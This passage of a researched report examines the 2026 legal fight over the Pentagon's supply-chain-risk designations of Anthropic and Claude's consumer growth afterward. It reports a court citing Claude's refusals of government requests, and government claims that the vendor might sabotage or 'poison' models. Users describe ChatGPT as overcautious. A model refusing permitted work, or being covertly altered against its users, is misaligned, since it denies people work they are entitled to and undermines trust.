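The injunction restored the situation that existed before the announcements of 27 February. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from lawfully moving to other suppliers. Lin delayed the injunction for seven days so that the government could ask a higher court for an emergency stay. The government appealed on 2 April but never asked for a stay, perhaps because the designation under the 2018 law was still in force.

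### The D.C. Circuit refuses a stay

Anthropic challenged that designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and asked the court to suspend it while the case was considered. The judges refused on 8 April.

The judges saw "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" on Anthropic's side, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. They weighed this against the prospect of courts managing how the military gets vital AI technology "during an active military conflict", the war with Iran. Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

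The refusal did not settle whether the designation was legal. The judges agreed that Anthropic deserved a quick decision and heard arguments on 19 May.

### Lin's final ruling

Lin ruled on 27 August that the government's measures were "illegal and baseless" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for the measures. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

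The government argued that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term would have been enough, and that the Pentagon would have stopped negotiating if the company's statements had been the problem. Lin disagreed. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years and given the company high security clearances. The government also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, so accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the supposed risk. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the negotiations: "I think we are very close here."

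The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later he did not repeat that claim. The government offered nothing to rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company had no access to installed models. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test every new version before the military uses it.

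Lin also found faults in the procedure. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, had written the risk assessment in place of the under secretary for intelligence. The government's records did not show which milder measures Hegseth had considered. Meanwhile, other officials were discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model, for cybersecurity and other national purposes.

All this is strong evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage, but weaker evidence that it punished Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth had threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal, which suggests he was punishing the company for its position in the negotiations. But by then the press had been covering the quarrel for weeks, and Amodei had published an essay and given an interview about the same issues. Michael's memo also listed the publicity among its reasons.

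Lin set aside the designation under the 2010 law, the ban on contractors and the steps several agencies had taken to carry out Trump's order. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled in favor of some agencies that had taken only interim measures.

### The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, both appointed by Trump.

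In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. The judges also cited a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. They thought the dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

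Lin had interpreted similar evidence very differently. She found no sign that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suspected malice behind the refusals it encountered in 2025, or was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed them. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in the military operation, and the government did not dispute this. The evidence gives some reason to worry that Claude might sometimes refuse an order, but little reason to worry that Anthropic would sabotage it.

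The wording of the 2018 law made that distinction less important. The 2010 law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 law covers "any person" and includes those who "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation to deny or disrupt its use. On a broad reading, a supplier that openly builds refusals into its product could fall under the law without any hostile intent. Anthropic objected that this gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a narrower set of threats.

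The reading could affect other AI companies, since they also train their models to refuse some requests. The government had conceded in Lin's court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the trade group CCIA warned of wider uncertainty for contractors. CCIA represents technology companies and had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, so its warning is unsurprising.

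The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It also held that the Pentagon had met the company's right to a hearing by notifying it promptly and letting it contest the decision afterwards. The 2018 law allows such a delay in urgent national security cases, but Lin had found no urgency.

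Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Clearinghouse writes that she thought Anthropic fell within the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. That view would support the majority, so Clearinghouse probably left out a "not".

### Why Anthropic could win while a designation stayed in force

Lin could set aside only the designation made under the 2010 law, because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review designations under the 2018 law.

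| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Judge Lin's, in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
| Final ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September |
| Effect | Designation set aside | Designation in force |
| Still pending in the autumn | The government's appeal to the Ninth Circuit | Anthropic's request for a rehearing |

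In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work for it. But Lin's ruling prevents the government from enforcing Trump's order to civilian agencies or Hegseth's ban on contractors doing other business with Anthropic.

Michael accused Anthropic of shopping for a friendly court in California and called the D.C. case the more important one. Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco, so it had an ordinary reason to sue there. Michael was right that the D.C. case mattered more to the Pentagon, because the designation at issue in that case was enough by itself to exclude Claude from the Pentagon's work. However, appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit, not the D.C. Circuit. The Ninth Circuit had paused the government's appeal in April to wait for the D.C. ruling, and the appeal was still open in October.

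On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or by the full D.C. Circuit. The full court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but Anthropic can also point to the split vote and to Lin's opposite conclusion about nearly the same events.

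### The phase-out

The Pentagon replaced Claude while the cases continued. By 10 September it had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models, Michael told reporters (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It had moved Palantir's work months earlier, including Maven, a system the military uses in its operations. Michael expected to finish by the end of September. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had told the broadcaster it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products".

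The move took slightly longer than planned. Trump's six months ended in late August, and the 180 days in the removal order ended at the start of September. Still, the Pentagon replaced the only model on the military's most sensitive systems in about seven months, during a war, which suggests that it depended on Claude less than officials had feared in February.

The replacements included OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. He had led the break with Anthropic, so his comparison is not neutral. He also said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, whichever company made it.

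One anonymous official was less pleased with the Pentagon's tools. The official paid for Claude at home and said it did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The difference mostly reflects the limits of those systems, because GenAI.mil did not let staff build AI agents or connect the models to their email.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Anthropic lost its Pentagon agreement, which was worth at most $200 million. Its business with the department had ended by October, but the exact date is unclear. Clearinghouse says the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the March notice, but the government later argued in Lin's court that it had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts. The Pentagon may have cancelled only some of them, or it may have begun cancellations that Lin's injunction interrupted.

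Anthropic also lost work outside defence. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration.

The largest estimate of the losses came from Anthropic, which told Lin it could lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if all the measures stood, including 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients. Even $2 billion would have been about a tenth of its annual revenue as of early March. The government did not rebut the estimate, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in making it high. Lin blocked the broadest measures within a month, so the loss probably never reached that size.

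Anthropic also lost a possible investor over the dispute. 1789 Capital, a venture firm with ties to Donald Trump Jr., dropped its plan to put several hundred million dollars into the company. The government pointed out in court that Anthropic's valuation had still risen. Lin replied that this happened while her injunction was protecting the company. Anthropic went public in November, with the designation under the 2018 law still in force.

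## Whether the new users stayed, March to December 2026

The number of Americans using Claude each day grew while Anthropic and the government argued in court. Apptopia estimates that the app had twelve times as many daily US users in May as at the start of the year. The number peaked in June, three months after downloads did. By August it had fallen by about an eighth from its peak but was still roughly four times as high as in February.

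### Claude's share of daily users

These are Apptopia's estimates of each app's share of daily US chatbot users:

| Month | Claude | ChatGPT | Meta AI in the total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5% | 45.3% | No |
| February | nearly 4% | 42% | No |
| March | 10% | 38.7% | No |
| April | 13.1% | 38.1% | No |
| May | about 17% | – | No |
| July | 16.6% | – | Yes |
| August | 14.4% | – | Yes |

Claude's daily users grew 167% in March. Apptopia's head of research, Tom Grant, said this looked "like a step function, not a trend line", meaning a single sudden jump, but the growth continued for the next two months. Claude's share grew by about 30% in April and again in May, while the total number of chatbot users shrank slightly. Its users must therefore have grown by a little under 30% a month, well after ChatGPT had retaken first place on the chart.

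The table seems to show Claude's share slipping between May and July, but on a like-for-like count it rose. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), the brief on June's figures, added Meta AI, the chatbot app of Facebook's owner, to the total. Meta AI had 18% of the total in July, according to Blacker (2026), in *GenAI Chatbots*, so without it Claude's share would have been:

16.6% ÷ (1 − 0.18) ≈ 20%

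The same correction gives 17.5% for August, about the same as in May. Claude's share also rose because Microsoft's Copilot app lost 84% of its daily US users between March and July. When people leave one app in the group, the others' shares rise even if they gain no users.

Claude's user numbers avoid both problems, and they show a real decline of about 6% in July and 7% in August. Apptopia's September brief, also titled *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), calls Claude's rise a "magical run" that is over "for now". Chatbot apps as a group, leaving out Copilot, also lost 3.4% of their daily users in August, their third monthly fall in a row, so Claude's loss was about twice as steep. Holidays may explain some of Claude's decline, since many people use it for work or study, but August is too early to tell whether those users came back.

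ChatGPT was also losing daily US users. It had 12% fewer in May than at the start of the year and lost another 1.7% in June, although its share rose that month for the first time in eleven months because the rest of the group shrank faster. A rough estimate puts its August share at about 39%. Meta AI had 17.7% that month, Gemini 17.2% and Claude 14.4%, which leaves about 51% for ChatGPT and the smaller apps. The estimate subtracts 12% for the smaller apps, assuming that Grok kept its June share of nearly 9% and that Perplexity and DeepSeek kept their combined March share of 3%. On that estimate, ChatGPT had less than three times as many daily users as Claude in August, down from thirty times as many in January.

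### How many people that is

Apptopia's figures for user shares are easier to trust than its user counts. Blacker puts Meta AI at 2 million daily US users in July, which implies about 11 million for the whole group, including 1.8 million for Claude and a little over 4 million for ChatGPT. But Similarweb estimated in early March that more than 20 million people opened the ChatGPT app each day, apparently in the United States alone.

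Apptopia's number is probably the one that is too low. According to its May brief, 35% of the people it tracks used AI apps in April. If that holds for American adults generally, about 90 million people used them, and only one in eight of those would have opened a chatbot on a given day. That seems low for apps that people use for 20 minutes or more at a time. An error that affects all the apps equally would not change their shares, but if Apptopia misses ChatGPT's users more often than Claude's, Claude's true share is smaller than the table shows.

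Claude's share was lower in Sensor Tower's worldwide figures. At the end of May, Claude had 10.3% of the market, against 46% for ChatGPT and 27.7% for Gemini, according to The American Bazaar's summary of the firm's State of AI report. In the same report, Claude had 245 million monthly users, Gemini had 662 million and ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion.

On those numbers, ChatGPT was about four and a half times Claude's size. In early March the same firm had put ChatGPT's mobile audience at sixty times Claude's. Growth explains only part of the difference, because Claude's daily US users rose a little more than fourfold between February and May, which would lower the ratio only to about fourteen. The later figure probably includes people who use the website, where Claude has always been stronger.

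### Fewer downloads, more users

Apptopia estimates that Americans downloaded Claude 7.4 million times in March and 3.2 million times in August, a fall of 57%. In its brief on March, Apptopia did not say which country the 7.4 million covered, but in its September brief it compared the two months in a discussion of US downloads. Read as a US figure, Apptopia's March estimate is well above Appfigures'.

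Part of the later fall was common to all chatbots, since US downloads of the eight largest apps fell 28% over the same months. Claude's August total was still higher than February's, which included the Super Bowl campaign.

Users can keep growing while downloads fall because downloads measure only arrivals. In a simple model:

users this month = users last month × (1 − churn) + newcomers

Suppose an app starts with 1 million users and loses 30% of them every month. A news story brings a rush of newcomers in March, and then fewer people join each month:

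| Month | Newcomers | Users at the end of the month |
|---|---|---|
| March | 1.5 million | 2.20 million |
| April | 1.2 million | 2.74 million |
| May | 1.0 million | 2.92 million |
| June | 0.9 million | 2.94 million |
| July | 0.8 million | 2.86 million |
| August | 0.7 million | 2.70 million |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, newcomers peak in March and then decline, but the total number of users grows until June because more people are still joining than leaving. After June more people leave than join, so the total falls. Claude's user numbers rose and fell in a similar way. Its growth in the spring and decline in the summer could therefore both have happened without people changing their minds about it.

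Real churn is not the same for everyone. Apptopia sorted users of all AI apps by how often they used them and followed them from month to month up to April:

- Almost no high-frequency users quit, and 68% were still high-frequency users a month later.
- About a third of medium-frequency users stayed at that level. Another 17% moved up, and roughly half used AI less or quit.
- Half of low-frequency users quit each month.

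After a rush, most casual users quit within a few months, and those who remain are much less likely to leave. About a quarter of those who quit return in any given month. Many of them presumably still have the app on their phones, so they don't need to download it again.

The number of daily users can also grow because existing users open Claude more often. Someone who uses it two days a week adds, on average, two-sevenths of a user to the daily count, and a full user once they start using it every day. Frequent use was becoming more common across AI apps as a whole, with high-frequency users rising from 6.8% of Apptopia's panel in December to 8.5% in April.

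Claude's heaviest users also spent more time in the app at first. The top 10% averaged 139 minutes a day in March, up from 98 in February, and Apptopia put their churn at 12%. That figure can't be compared with the 36% Apptopia reported for February, which covered all of Claude's users. By August, the heaviest users' daily time had fallen back to about January's level.

### Did the March arrivals themselves stay?

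None of these totals track individual users, so Claude could in principle have lost nearly everyone who joined in March and replaced them with others, though falling downloads make this less plausible.

The most direct evidence comes from Claude's website. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports Similarweb's finding that 45% of new claude.ai users were still using the site six months later, up from 25% previously. The article appeared on 25 September, when six months had passed only for people who had joined by late March, so the 45% may include many who came during the dispute. If so, they stayed at a much higher rate than earlier newcomers, but more than half had left by the autumn. People who signed up on a computer may have been more serious about Claude than people who installed a free app because it was in the news.

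Sensor Tower's report also found that Claude's retention rate was approaching ChatGPT's. Apptopia compared the habits of ChatGPT users in the 30 days before and after they downloaded Claude. Afterward, they spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT, averaging 24.9 minutes a day there and 26.1 in Claude. In the three other pairs of apps Apptopia studied, people who tried a new chatbot then spent more time in their old one. However, these averages cover only the days on which someone opened the app, so a person who tried Claude once and gave up hardly affects them.

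### Consumer revenue

Spending in Claude's app grew about as fast as its audience. The data firm AppMagic estimates that customers worldwide spent $7.5 million in the app in January and $97.2 million in July. ChatGPT's app took in $312.2 million in July, only 28% more than in January. Spending in Claude's app therefore rose from 3% of spending in ChatGPT's in January to 31% in July.

AppMagic gave these estimates to the financial news site Benzinga, and 鞭牛士's *Claude移动端7月收入9720万美元，同比增幅近1200%* (2026) relayed them in Chinese. The headline describes the increase of almost 1,200% as year-on-year, but the article compares July with January. The estimates cover purchases through Apple's and Google's app stores, but not subscriptions bought on the web, contracts with businesses or API sales.

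The ten largest AI apps together took in $487.3 million in July, up 68% since January, and Claude accounted for about 45% of the increase. Claude's worldwide downloads fell 3.5% from June to July, to 16.6 million, but its revenue still rose 8.8%. Some people use the free version for a while before they start paying, so revenue can lag behind use, just as use lags behind downloads.

According to Ariel, Claude was not among the ten highest-earning apps in April, when the tenth earned about $70 million after the stores' fees. Sensor Tower ranked it eighth in the world by revenue in the third quarter, up two places. 吳 (2026) reported in *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* that ChatGPT passed TikTok to take first place for the first time. The decline in Claude's US audience over the summer had therefore not lowered its revenue ranking by the end of September.

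Less data is available for the autumn. 非凡产研's *全球AI App收入榜单来了，Claude用8%的用户收到21%的钱* (2026), a Chinese ranking from early November, shows Claude with 8% as many users as ChatGPT and apparently 21.8% as much revenue, or about 2.7 times as much revenue per user. That revenue ratio is lower than AppMagic's for July, but the two rankings may well count different things, so the difference is poor evidence of a decline.

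### The share prospectus

Anthropic knows how many people use Claude but chose not to publish the number in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, gives no count of daily users, monthly users or paying subscribers, as 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026) points out.

The prospectus reports subscription revenue of $3.222 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $789 million in all of 2025. These figures combine individual and business plans, so they don't show how much the new consumers contributed. Subscriptions made up about a fifth of the company's revenue for the half-year, which was $16.286 billion according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. The app's share is much smaller, with AppMagic's July estimate equal to about 2.5% of Anthropic's average monthly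 revenue in the second quarter.

Sensor Tower's report claims that 13% of Claude's users pay. If that were true of all 245 million monthly users, 32 million subscribers paying $20 a month would bring in about $640 million a month. Anthropic averaged $537 million a month from all subscriptions, including business plans, in the first half. The two numbers don't strictly conflict, because subscriptions were growing quickly, but the 13% more likely describes American users, whom The American Bazaar was discussing when it gave the figure.

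Anthropic books the cost of serving free users under sales and marketing. According to 极客公园, the company says in its prospectus that Claude has spread largely through software developers and other professionals who start using it themselves and then press their employers to adopt it. Someone who installed Claude in March and never paid could still have brought in revenue through an employer. The company warns that such conversions may not happen, and it doesn't say how many did.

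### Later leaders of the chart

Claude does not seem to have returned to No. 1 on the US Top Free chart after 9 March. A brief return could have gone unreported, because news sites write about the chart mainly when an app leads it for the first time.

Claude continued to rise in the worldwide rankings after it lost first place in the United States. By Ariel's estimates, it was the fourth most downloaded app in Apple's store in March and the third in April, when it had 10.9 million downloads. ChatGPT had 15.5 million in April, and Gemini, which had been first in March, had 15.4 million.

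ChatGPT lost the top spot in the US App Store again on 18 September, this time to Muse (Hall, 2026, *Meta's new Muse AI agent app overtakes ChatGPT as top iPhone app*). Muse is a Meta app for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. No boycott was involved, and the app had been out for about two weeks, so it reached the top through growing demand rather than first-day curiosity.

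### Goya and Lyft

Two earlier political disputes also caused brands to gain or lose customers suddenly. In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya Foods, which sells beans and other Latin American staples, praised President Trump at the White House. Opponents called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters responded by urging people to buy more Goya products.

Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu studied household purchases of Goya products in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (2022). Calls to boycott Goya dominated social media, but its sales rose by 22%, with the largest increase in heavily Republican counties. The gain disappeared within three weeks.

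The gap between what people posted and what they bought resembles what happened to ChatGPT in March, when uninstalls tripled but daily use hardly changed. Claude's new users stayed far longer than Goya's extra sales lasted. One likely reason is that Goya's supporters had to keep buying beans to keep sales up, and a household needs only so many cans. An app stays on the phone, and a subscription renews unless the customer cancels it. Many people who tried Claude also had a practical reason to keep using it after they stopped thinking about the Pentagon.

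Lyft is the closer parallel. On 28 January 2017 New York taxi drivers stopped picking up passengers at Kennedy Airport for an hour, in protest at Trump's ban on travellers from seven mostly Muslim countries. Uber announced that it had switched off its higher peak prices there, which many people took as an attempt to profit from the strike. The hashtag #DeleteUber spread, Lyft pledged $1 million to the American Civil Liberties Union, and the next day Lyft passed Uber in the App Store.

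Uber said in its 2019 share prospectus that hundreds of thousands of people had stopped using its service within days of the boycott. Lyft reported in its own prospectus that year that its share of the US market rose from 22% in December 2016 to 39% in December 2018, almost two years after the boycott. The boycott can explain only part of that gain, because Lyft also expanded into many new cities in 2017 and Uber had a series of other scandals that year, including allegations of sexual harassment that contributed to its chief executive's departure.

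## How much of the rise the dispute explains

Writers who covered Claude's rise explained it in different ways. Lee, at Sensor Tower, credited Anthropic's refusal to give way to the Pentagon, which implies that people downloaded Claude because they approved of the refusal. Digiday's *In graphic detail* agreed, and suggested that the $200 million Anthropic gave up might turn out to be Silicon Valley's best marketing spend in years. Quiroz-Gutierrez put more weight on anger at OpenAI, whose Pentagon deal "may have handed its biggest rival a victory".

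George Landrith, who had led a coalition urging Hegseth to cancel Anthropic's contract, called the outcome a "branding coup" in the Washington Examiner's *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR*. Publicity can attract people who have no opinion about the dispute but are curious about an app they keep hearing about.

Apptopia thought Claude was growing regardless of the dispute, and called its success "largely a case of product advancement and app install campaigns". According to Axios, product launches had already made Claude popular with businesses, and the dispute then spread that popularity to the general public.

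Lee and Apptopia contradict each other less than their wording suggests. Lee was explaining a jump over a few days, while Apptopia was explaining the whole of February, when Claude's share of daily users more than doubled before the government acted. Apptopia also conceded that the pace of Claude's downloads picked up as the dispute intensified.

### The order of events

Lee estimates that Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday 27 February and 51% on Saturday, so a little over a third of the two-day increase came on Friday. Trump did not post until mid-afternoon on Friday, and Altman announced OpenAI's deal late that evening. The only parts of the dispute most of Friday's new users could have been reacting to were the ultimatum and Amodei's refusal the night before.

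Anger at OpenAI can therefore explain at most about two-thirds of the two-day increase. It probably explains much less, because people who downloaded Claude on Saturday had also just heard that the government was blacklisting Anthropic.

Digiday's figures, from Similarweb, show the largest jump a day later, with Claude's US downloads rising 69% on Sunday 1 March to 185,510, which implies about 110,000 on Saturday. If Similarweb has the days right, more of the growth followed OpenAI's deal. But Similarweb also shows ChatGPT's downloads rising 3.7% that Sunday, while Lee reports a 5% fall, and public anger would be unlikely to raise ChatGPT's downloads.

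Google's Gemini offers a useful comparison, since Google had no part in the quarrel. Lee estimates that Gemini's US downloads grew 9% day-over-day, against an average of 2% in the previous 30 days. Lee's post misprints the first date of this period, but it is almost certainly the same Friday and Saturday. If 9% was the daily average, Gemini's downloads rose about 19% in two days while Claude's rose 107%:

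2.07 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 1.74

Claude's downloads grew about 74% more than they would have if they had kept pace with Gemini's. ChatGPT's downloads also rose on the Friday, by 14%, so something was increasing downloads of chatbots in general that day, perhaps the amount of news about AI. The comparison with Gemini may understate the dispute's effect on Claude's downloads, because some people who left ChatGPT in protest probably chose Gemini.

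OpenAI also got heavy news coverage on Saturday, yet Lee reports that ChatGPT's downloads fell 13%. If publicity raised downloads whatever people thought of the company, ChatGPT's should not have fallen. The fall is evidence that opinion mattered. It doesn't show that publicity mattered little, because more coverage could hardly win new users for ChatGPT, which nearly everyone had already heard of, while many Americans were hearing of Claude for the first time.

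### Projecting the earlier climb

Claude was sixth on the US chart on 25 February and fourth on the 26th. If it had kept climbing at that rate, it would have reached first place by the weekend regardless of what Trump, Hegseth and Altman did.

Chart ranks are a poor basis for such a projection, because the difference in downloads between two places varies greatly. Battelle (2026), in *Will Anthropic Pivot to Consumer?*, recalls that the Super Bowl took Claude from 41st to seventh with only 32% more US downloads. If the same relation between downloads and rank held near the top, Claude could have moved from fourth to first with about 24% more. It would have needed 164% more if downloads were proportional to rank^−0.7, the steeper of the curves that app-analytics firms might fit. A rank also depends on other apps' downloads, and an app that is fourth because three others have had unusually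 few downloads that week will stop climbing when they recover.

Downloads themselves are a better guide. Ariel's estimates for Appfigures rise from about 63,000 a day in mid-January to about 200,000 on 20 February, an average of roughly 3.2% a day. On Lee's estimates, daily downloads then multiplied by about 2.8 between Thursday 26 February and Monday 2 March, if the US growth rates for the first two days and the worldwide rates for the next two describe the same trend. The share of Monday's downloads that needs a further explanation depends on what would otherwise have happened:

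| Assumed growth from Thursday to Monday without the events of 27 February | Share of Monday's downloads above that level |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| 3.2% a day, as in the five weeks to 20 February | 60% |
| Gemini's 9% a day for two days, then its usual 2% | 56% |

The three estimates are close together because Claude's jump was so much larger than any ordinary growth. They may be too low, since the ultimatum of 24 February had probably already raised Thursday's downloads.

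Apptopia's explanation, advertising, fits the timing of these few days poorly. A campaign could double downloads over a weekend, but Anthropic would have had to increase its spending on exactly the right days, and Apptopia gives no evidence that it did. The tool for importing history from other chatbots is a more plausible alternative. Gold dates it to 27 February, which would fit the jump, but Battelle writes that Anthropic announced it on 2 March, together with free memory. If Battelle is right, the tool came too late to explain the weekend's rise, though it may have helped to keep downloads high afterwards.

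The earlier trend matters much more over several months, and it is harder to estimate. Claude's share of US daily users grew from 1.5% in January to about 3.4% just before the break. At that pace, it would have passed 17% by late April without the blacklisting. It actually reached that level in May. But the Super Bowl campaign drove much of February's growth, and downloads had stopped rising by 17 February.

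The dispute explains less of the rise if the baseline is the growth of Claude's website in 2025. Battelle cites estimates of 16 million visits in January 2025 and 176 million in December, an average increase of about 24% a month. If Claude's share of app users had grown at that rate from the end of February, it would have been about 6.5% in late May. The dispute could have caused anywhere from almost none to three-quarters of the later gain in share, depending on which past trend would have continued. The true figure is probably well inside that range, since neither trend closely matches the growth of a phone app that has just had a big advertising push.

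Consumer spending on Claude also turned upwards before the dispute. Frommer (2026), in *Claude is getting consumers to spend real money on AI*, puts the turning point around the end of 2025, based on US card purchases tracked by the data firm Consumer Edge. In March the average paying customer spent $63 at Anthropic and $22 at OpenAI. Someone who subscribed to Claude as a political gesture would most likely have chosen the $20 plan. An average of $63 suggests that much of the money came from people who use Claude heavily for work and had little need of a political reason to pay for it.

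### Did ChatGPT's users switch?

Apptopia estimated in its June brief that 65.8% of Claude's users also used ChatGPT in May, up from 58.3% in January, even though boycotters had urged people in their slogans to replace ChatGPT with Claude. Over the same period, the share of ChatGPT's users who also used Claude rose from 1.4% to 3.7%. Apptopia concluded that Claude "is not stealing consumers on mobile from ChatGPT".

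The estimates don't quite support that. Both percentages describe the people who use both apps, so their ratio gives the size of Claude's audience relative to ChatGPT's. In January, for example, Claude had 1.4 ÷ 0.583 = 2.4 users for every 100 of ChatGPT's.

| For every 100 ChatGPT users | January | May |
|---|---|---|
| People who use both | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| People who use Claude but not ChatGPT | 1.0 | 1.9 |
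| All Claude users | 2.4 | 5.6 |

About 70% of Claude's net gain came from people who used both apps. The group that used only Claude nearly doubled, even though it became a smaller part of Claude's audience. That group includes anyone who deleted ChatGPT in March and stayed with Claude, but also anyone who never had the ChatGPT app or who now uses ChatGPT only on a computer. Even if all of them had switched, they would equal only about 2% of ChatGPT's users in May.

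Apptopia's percentages compare two months and do not follow individuals. A person who switched from ChatGPT to Claude on 28 February and reinstalled ChatGPT in April counts as a user of both in May. One who left for Gemini, or who tried Claude and then gave up chatbots, doesn't appear. By these figures, Claude's audience grew only 2.3-fold relative to ChatGPT's, far less than the twelvefold growth in its daily users. Apptopia may be counting everyone who opened an app during the month, in which case much of the growth in daily use came from people opening Claude more often.

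Claude grew about as quickly among Grok's users as among ChatGPT's. Apptopia reports that the overlap between Claude and Grok grew 171% between January and May. Among ChatGPT's users, Claude rose from 1.4% to 3.7%, a gain of 164%. If anger at OpenAI had been the main cause, one would expect Claude to have gained more among ChatGPT's users than among Grok's. The angriest ChatGPT users had left and so dropped out of the overlap, but they were too few to change the comparison much.

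Subscription receipts provide a better test because they show which customers stopped paying. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* follows Americans who share their emailed receipts with the firm and were paying for ChatGPT on 31 December 2025. By 30 June, 80.4% of the 40,857 people who had paid only for ChatGPT were still paying for it, compared with 72.5% of the 2,439 who had also paid for Claude. In this second group, 24.7% had kept only Claude and 5.0% had kept only ChatGPT.

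When people with both subscriptions dropped one, they usually dropped ChatGPT. About 670 of the 2,439 stopped paying for ChatGPT, but about 480 would have done so at everyone else's rate. These people had chosen Claude at least two months before the break, so they are not the March arrivals. YipitData gives no cancellation dates and warns that the figures show an association, not that Claude caused anyone to leave.

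Those who did leave had more than one complaint. In February, before the Pentagon deal, developers who were quitting said ChatGPT had become long-winded and overcautious, according to Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT*. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* argues that ChatGPT was already losing users because of advertising, stronger competitors and the ease of trying them. For people already inclined to leave, the deal may have affected only when they left.

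### Opinion polls and the missing survey

No published survey appears to have asked people who installed Claude in March why they did so. Pollsters asked about neighbouring subjects.

Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 US adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum (*Flash Survey*, 2026). Only 12% had heard "a lot" about the dispute, while 56% had heard little or nothing. Of those who knew about it, 50% thought penalising Anthropic would be government overreach and 35% thought it necessary for national security.

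Low awareness doesn't rule out the dispute as a cause of that week's climb, because 12% of American adults is about 32 million people. If one in a hundred of them had downloaded Claude, that would have been roughly two days' worth of its US downloads at the start of March.

Two weeks later, from 8 to 12 March, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* surveyed 1,541 registered voters online. After reading a short description of each side's position, 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth, while 21% were unsure. Democrats favoured Anthropic by 78% to 4% and independents by 60% to 17%, but Republicans favoured Hegseth by 62% to 14%.

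The nearly half of registered voters who approved amount to roughly 80 million people, while Claude had 7.4 million US downloads in all of March. Enough people approved to explain the rise, but the great majority of them did not install the app. Because approval split by party, most new users should have been Democrats and independents if approval, rather than publicity, drove the downloads. No app-analytics firm has published a breakdown of users by party.

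The tone of posts and articles about OpenAI changed more than the tone of those about Anthropic. The research firm Pulsar scored how positive they were, out of 100, from 20 February to 4 March. According to Digiday, Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 before the OpenAI deal to 63.9 after it, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3. OpenAI's fall accounts for about 70% of the widening gap. This favours the anger explanation, though the scores measure what people wrote, not what they installed. Digiday also points out that in the same week Anthropic had loosened a safety commitment, its pledge to pause training under certain conditions, and that the public seemed not to notice.

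Epoch AI came closest to measuring the rise with a proper sample. With the polling company Ipsos, it asked random samples of US adults which AI services they had used in the past week:

| Dates | Respondents | Used Claude in the past week | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
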